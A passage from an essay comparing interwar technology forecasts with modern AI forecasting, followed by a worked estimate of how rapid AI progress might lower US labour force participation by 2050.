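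One objection is that the interwar record contains few independent cases. Even if social consequences and devices were equally hard to predict, there would be a one in sixteen chance that consequences would prove harder for all four of aircraft, radio, synthetic chemicals and farm machinery. Wise's 1,556 predictions amount to fewer than 1,556 independent cases, because they all came from Americans of the same half-century.

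The scoring also differed, because historians had to decide decades later what Russell meant by "a subservient democracy", whereas forecasting panels agree on their scoring rules in advance. Some of the interwar writers' apparent failure to predict consequences may be due to vague wording, which precise questions would avoid. But precise questions would not help anyone think of a question as important as whether women would go out to work, which Wells missed.

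The horizons differ even more. Most scored AI forecasts looked ahead three years or less, and Tetlock's scored forecasts were mostly short-range as well. Institutions hardly have time to react in three years, so AI forecasters have yet to face the kind of question that interwar writers found hardest. The tournament didn't show whose long-range forecasts to trust either, because participants' accuracy on the 38 questions was unrelated to their views on the risk of catastrophe by 2100. Long-range forecasts also change a good deal with the news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* shows that during 2025 researchers at the AI Futures Project moved their predicted dates for AGI later, and that in 2026 two of them moved theirs earlier.

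AI may also differ from earlier technologies, such as aircraft, by speeding up its own development. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot survey of eight AI forecasting experts and ten superforecasters about what would follow if AI could automate AI research. Some people expect this to transform the economy, while others doubt that the effects would be that large. If the first group is right, extending past trends will give dates that are too late, and governments won't have the decades that Ogburn and Gilfillan expected between an invention and its effects. The *AI 2027* scorecard shows little sign of such acceleration so far. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that by the end of 2025 AI was speeding up research less than their scenario had predicted, even though OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead of it.

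Self-acceleration is a strong reason not to apply interwar timetables to AI, but a weaker one to expect AI's social consequences to become easier to predict. Faster research would not by itself make courts, schools or hospitals change faster, so cultural lag could get worse.

### A worked example: American jobs in 2050

Karger and colleagues (2026) asked economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public how the American economy would fare if AI progress to 2030 were slow, moderate or rapid. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* points out that this design usefully separates beliefs about the technology from beliefs about how the economy would respond. Economists predicted that rapid progress would reduce labour force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, from 62% to 55% by 2050.

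Scored forecasts are most helpful for judging predictions about AI's capabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports that economists gave the rapid scenario a 14% chance. Forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI's test results, and the survey closed in February 2026, before that year's advances in mathematics. Both facts suggest that 14% is too low, but they don't show by how much, because good results in mathematics and coding are only part of what rapid progress would require.

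The participation forecast does not separately estimate how many employers will use AI. The best available evidence is the experts' forecast that AI use would grow 4.5-fold, from 4% of work hours in 2025 to 18% in 2030. The actual 2025 figure was 5.7%, and the same growth from there would give about 26% in 2030. AI use may therefore spread faster than the experts expected, but one result is a weak basis for a five-year forecast. Hours in which people use AI are still hours of paid work, so more AI use does not by itself mean less paid work.

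**Consequence.** Some of the seven-point fall would probably happen anyway as the population ages. HCAMag's *A.I. could push 10 million Americans out of the work force* shows participation at about 59% in 2050 even with slow AI progress. By Gilfillan's definition, the effect of rapid rather than slow progress is therefore about four points. That is about 11 million of the roughly 275 million Americans aged 16 or over, close to the 10 million fewer jobs in the study's summary.

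Other causes have changed participation by more than four points in the past. It rose by about eight points between 1965 and 2000, largely because more women took jobs, and has since fallen by about five. Even in 2050 it will be hard to tell how much of a fall AI caused. Earlier machines are an uncertain guide, since the photoelectric cell brought no lasting mass unemployment but the cotton picker replaced many farm workers. The economists were also unsure, and gave a one-in-ten chance that participation would fall below 45% in the rapid scenario.

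Most of the disagreement is about this last step. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes the finding that differences between the scenarios explained only 5.2% of the variance in the forecasts. Nearly all the rest came from different expectations about what the same AI would do to the economy. This doesn't prove that capabilities matter little, because the figure depends on the forecasters' belief that even rapid progress would have moderate effects. They expected rapid progress to raise annual economic growth to 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

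If 55% is the median of the economists' forecast for the rapid scenario, labour force participation has an even chance of ending up at or below 55% in that scenario. The chance of both rapid progress and such a fall is then 0.14 × 0.5, or 7%. Someone who doubled the chance of rapid progress to 28%, because forecasters have expected AI to progress too slowly, would get 14% for both. No scored forecast yet gives a comparable reason to change the 50% chance of the fall. The tournament's question about labour force participation in developed countries, due for scoring in 2030, may provide one.
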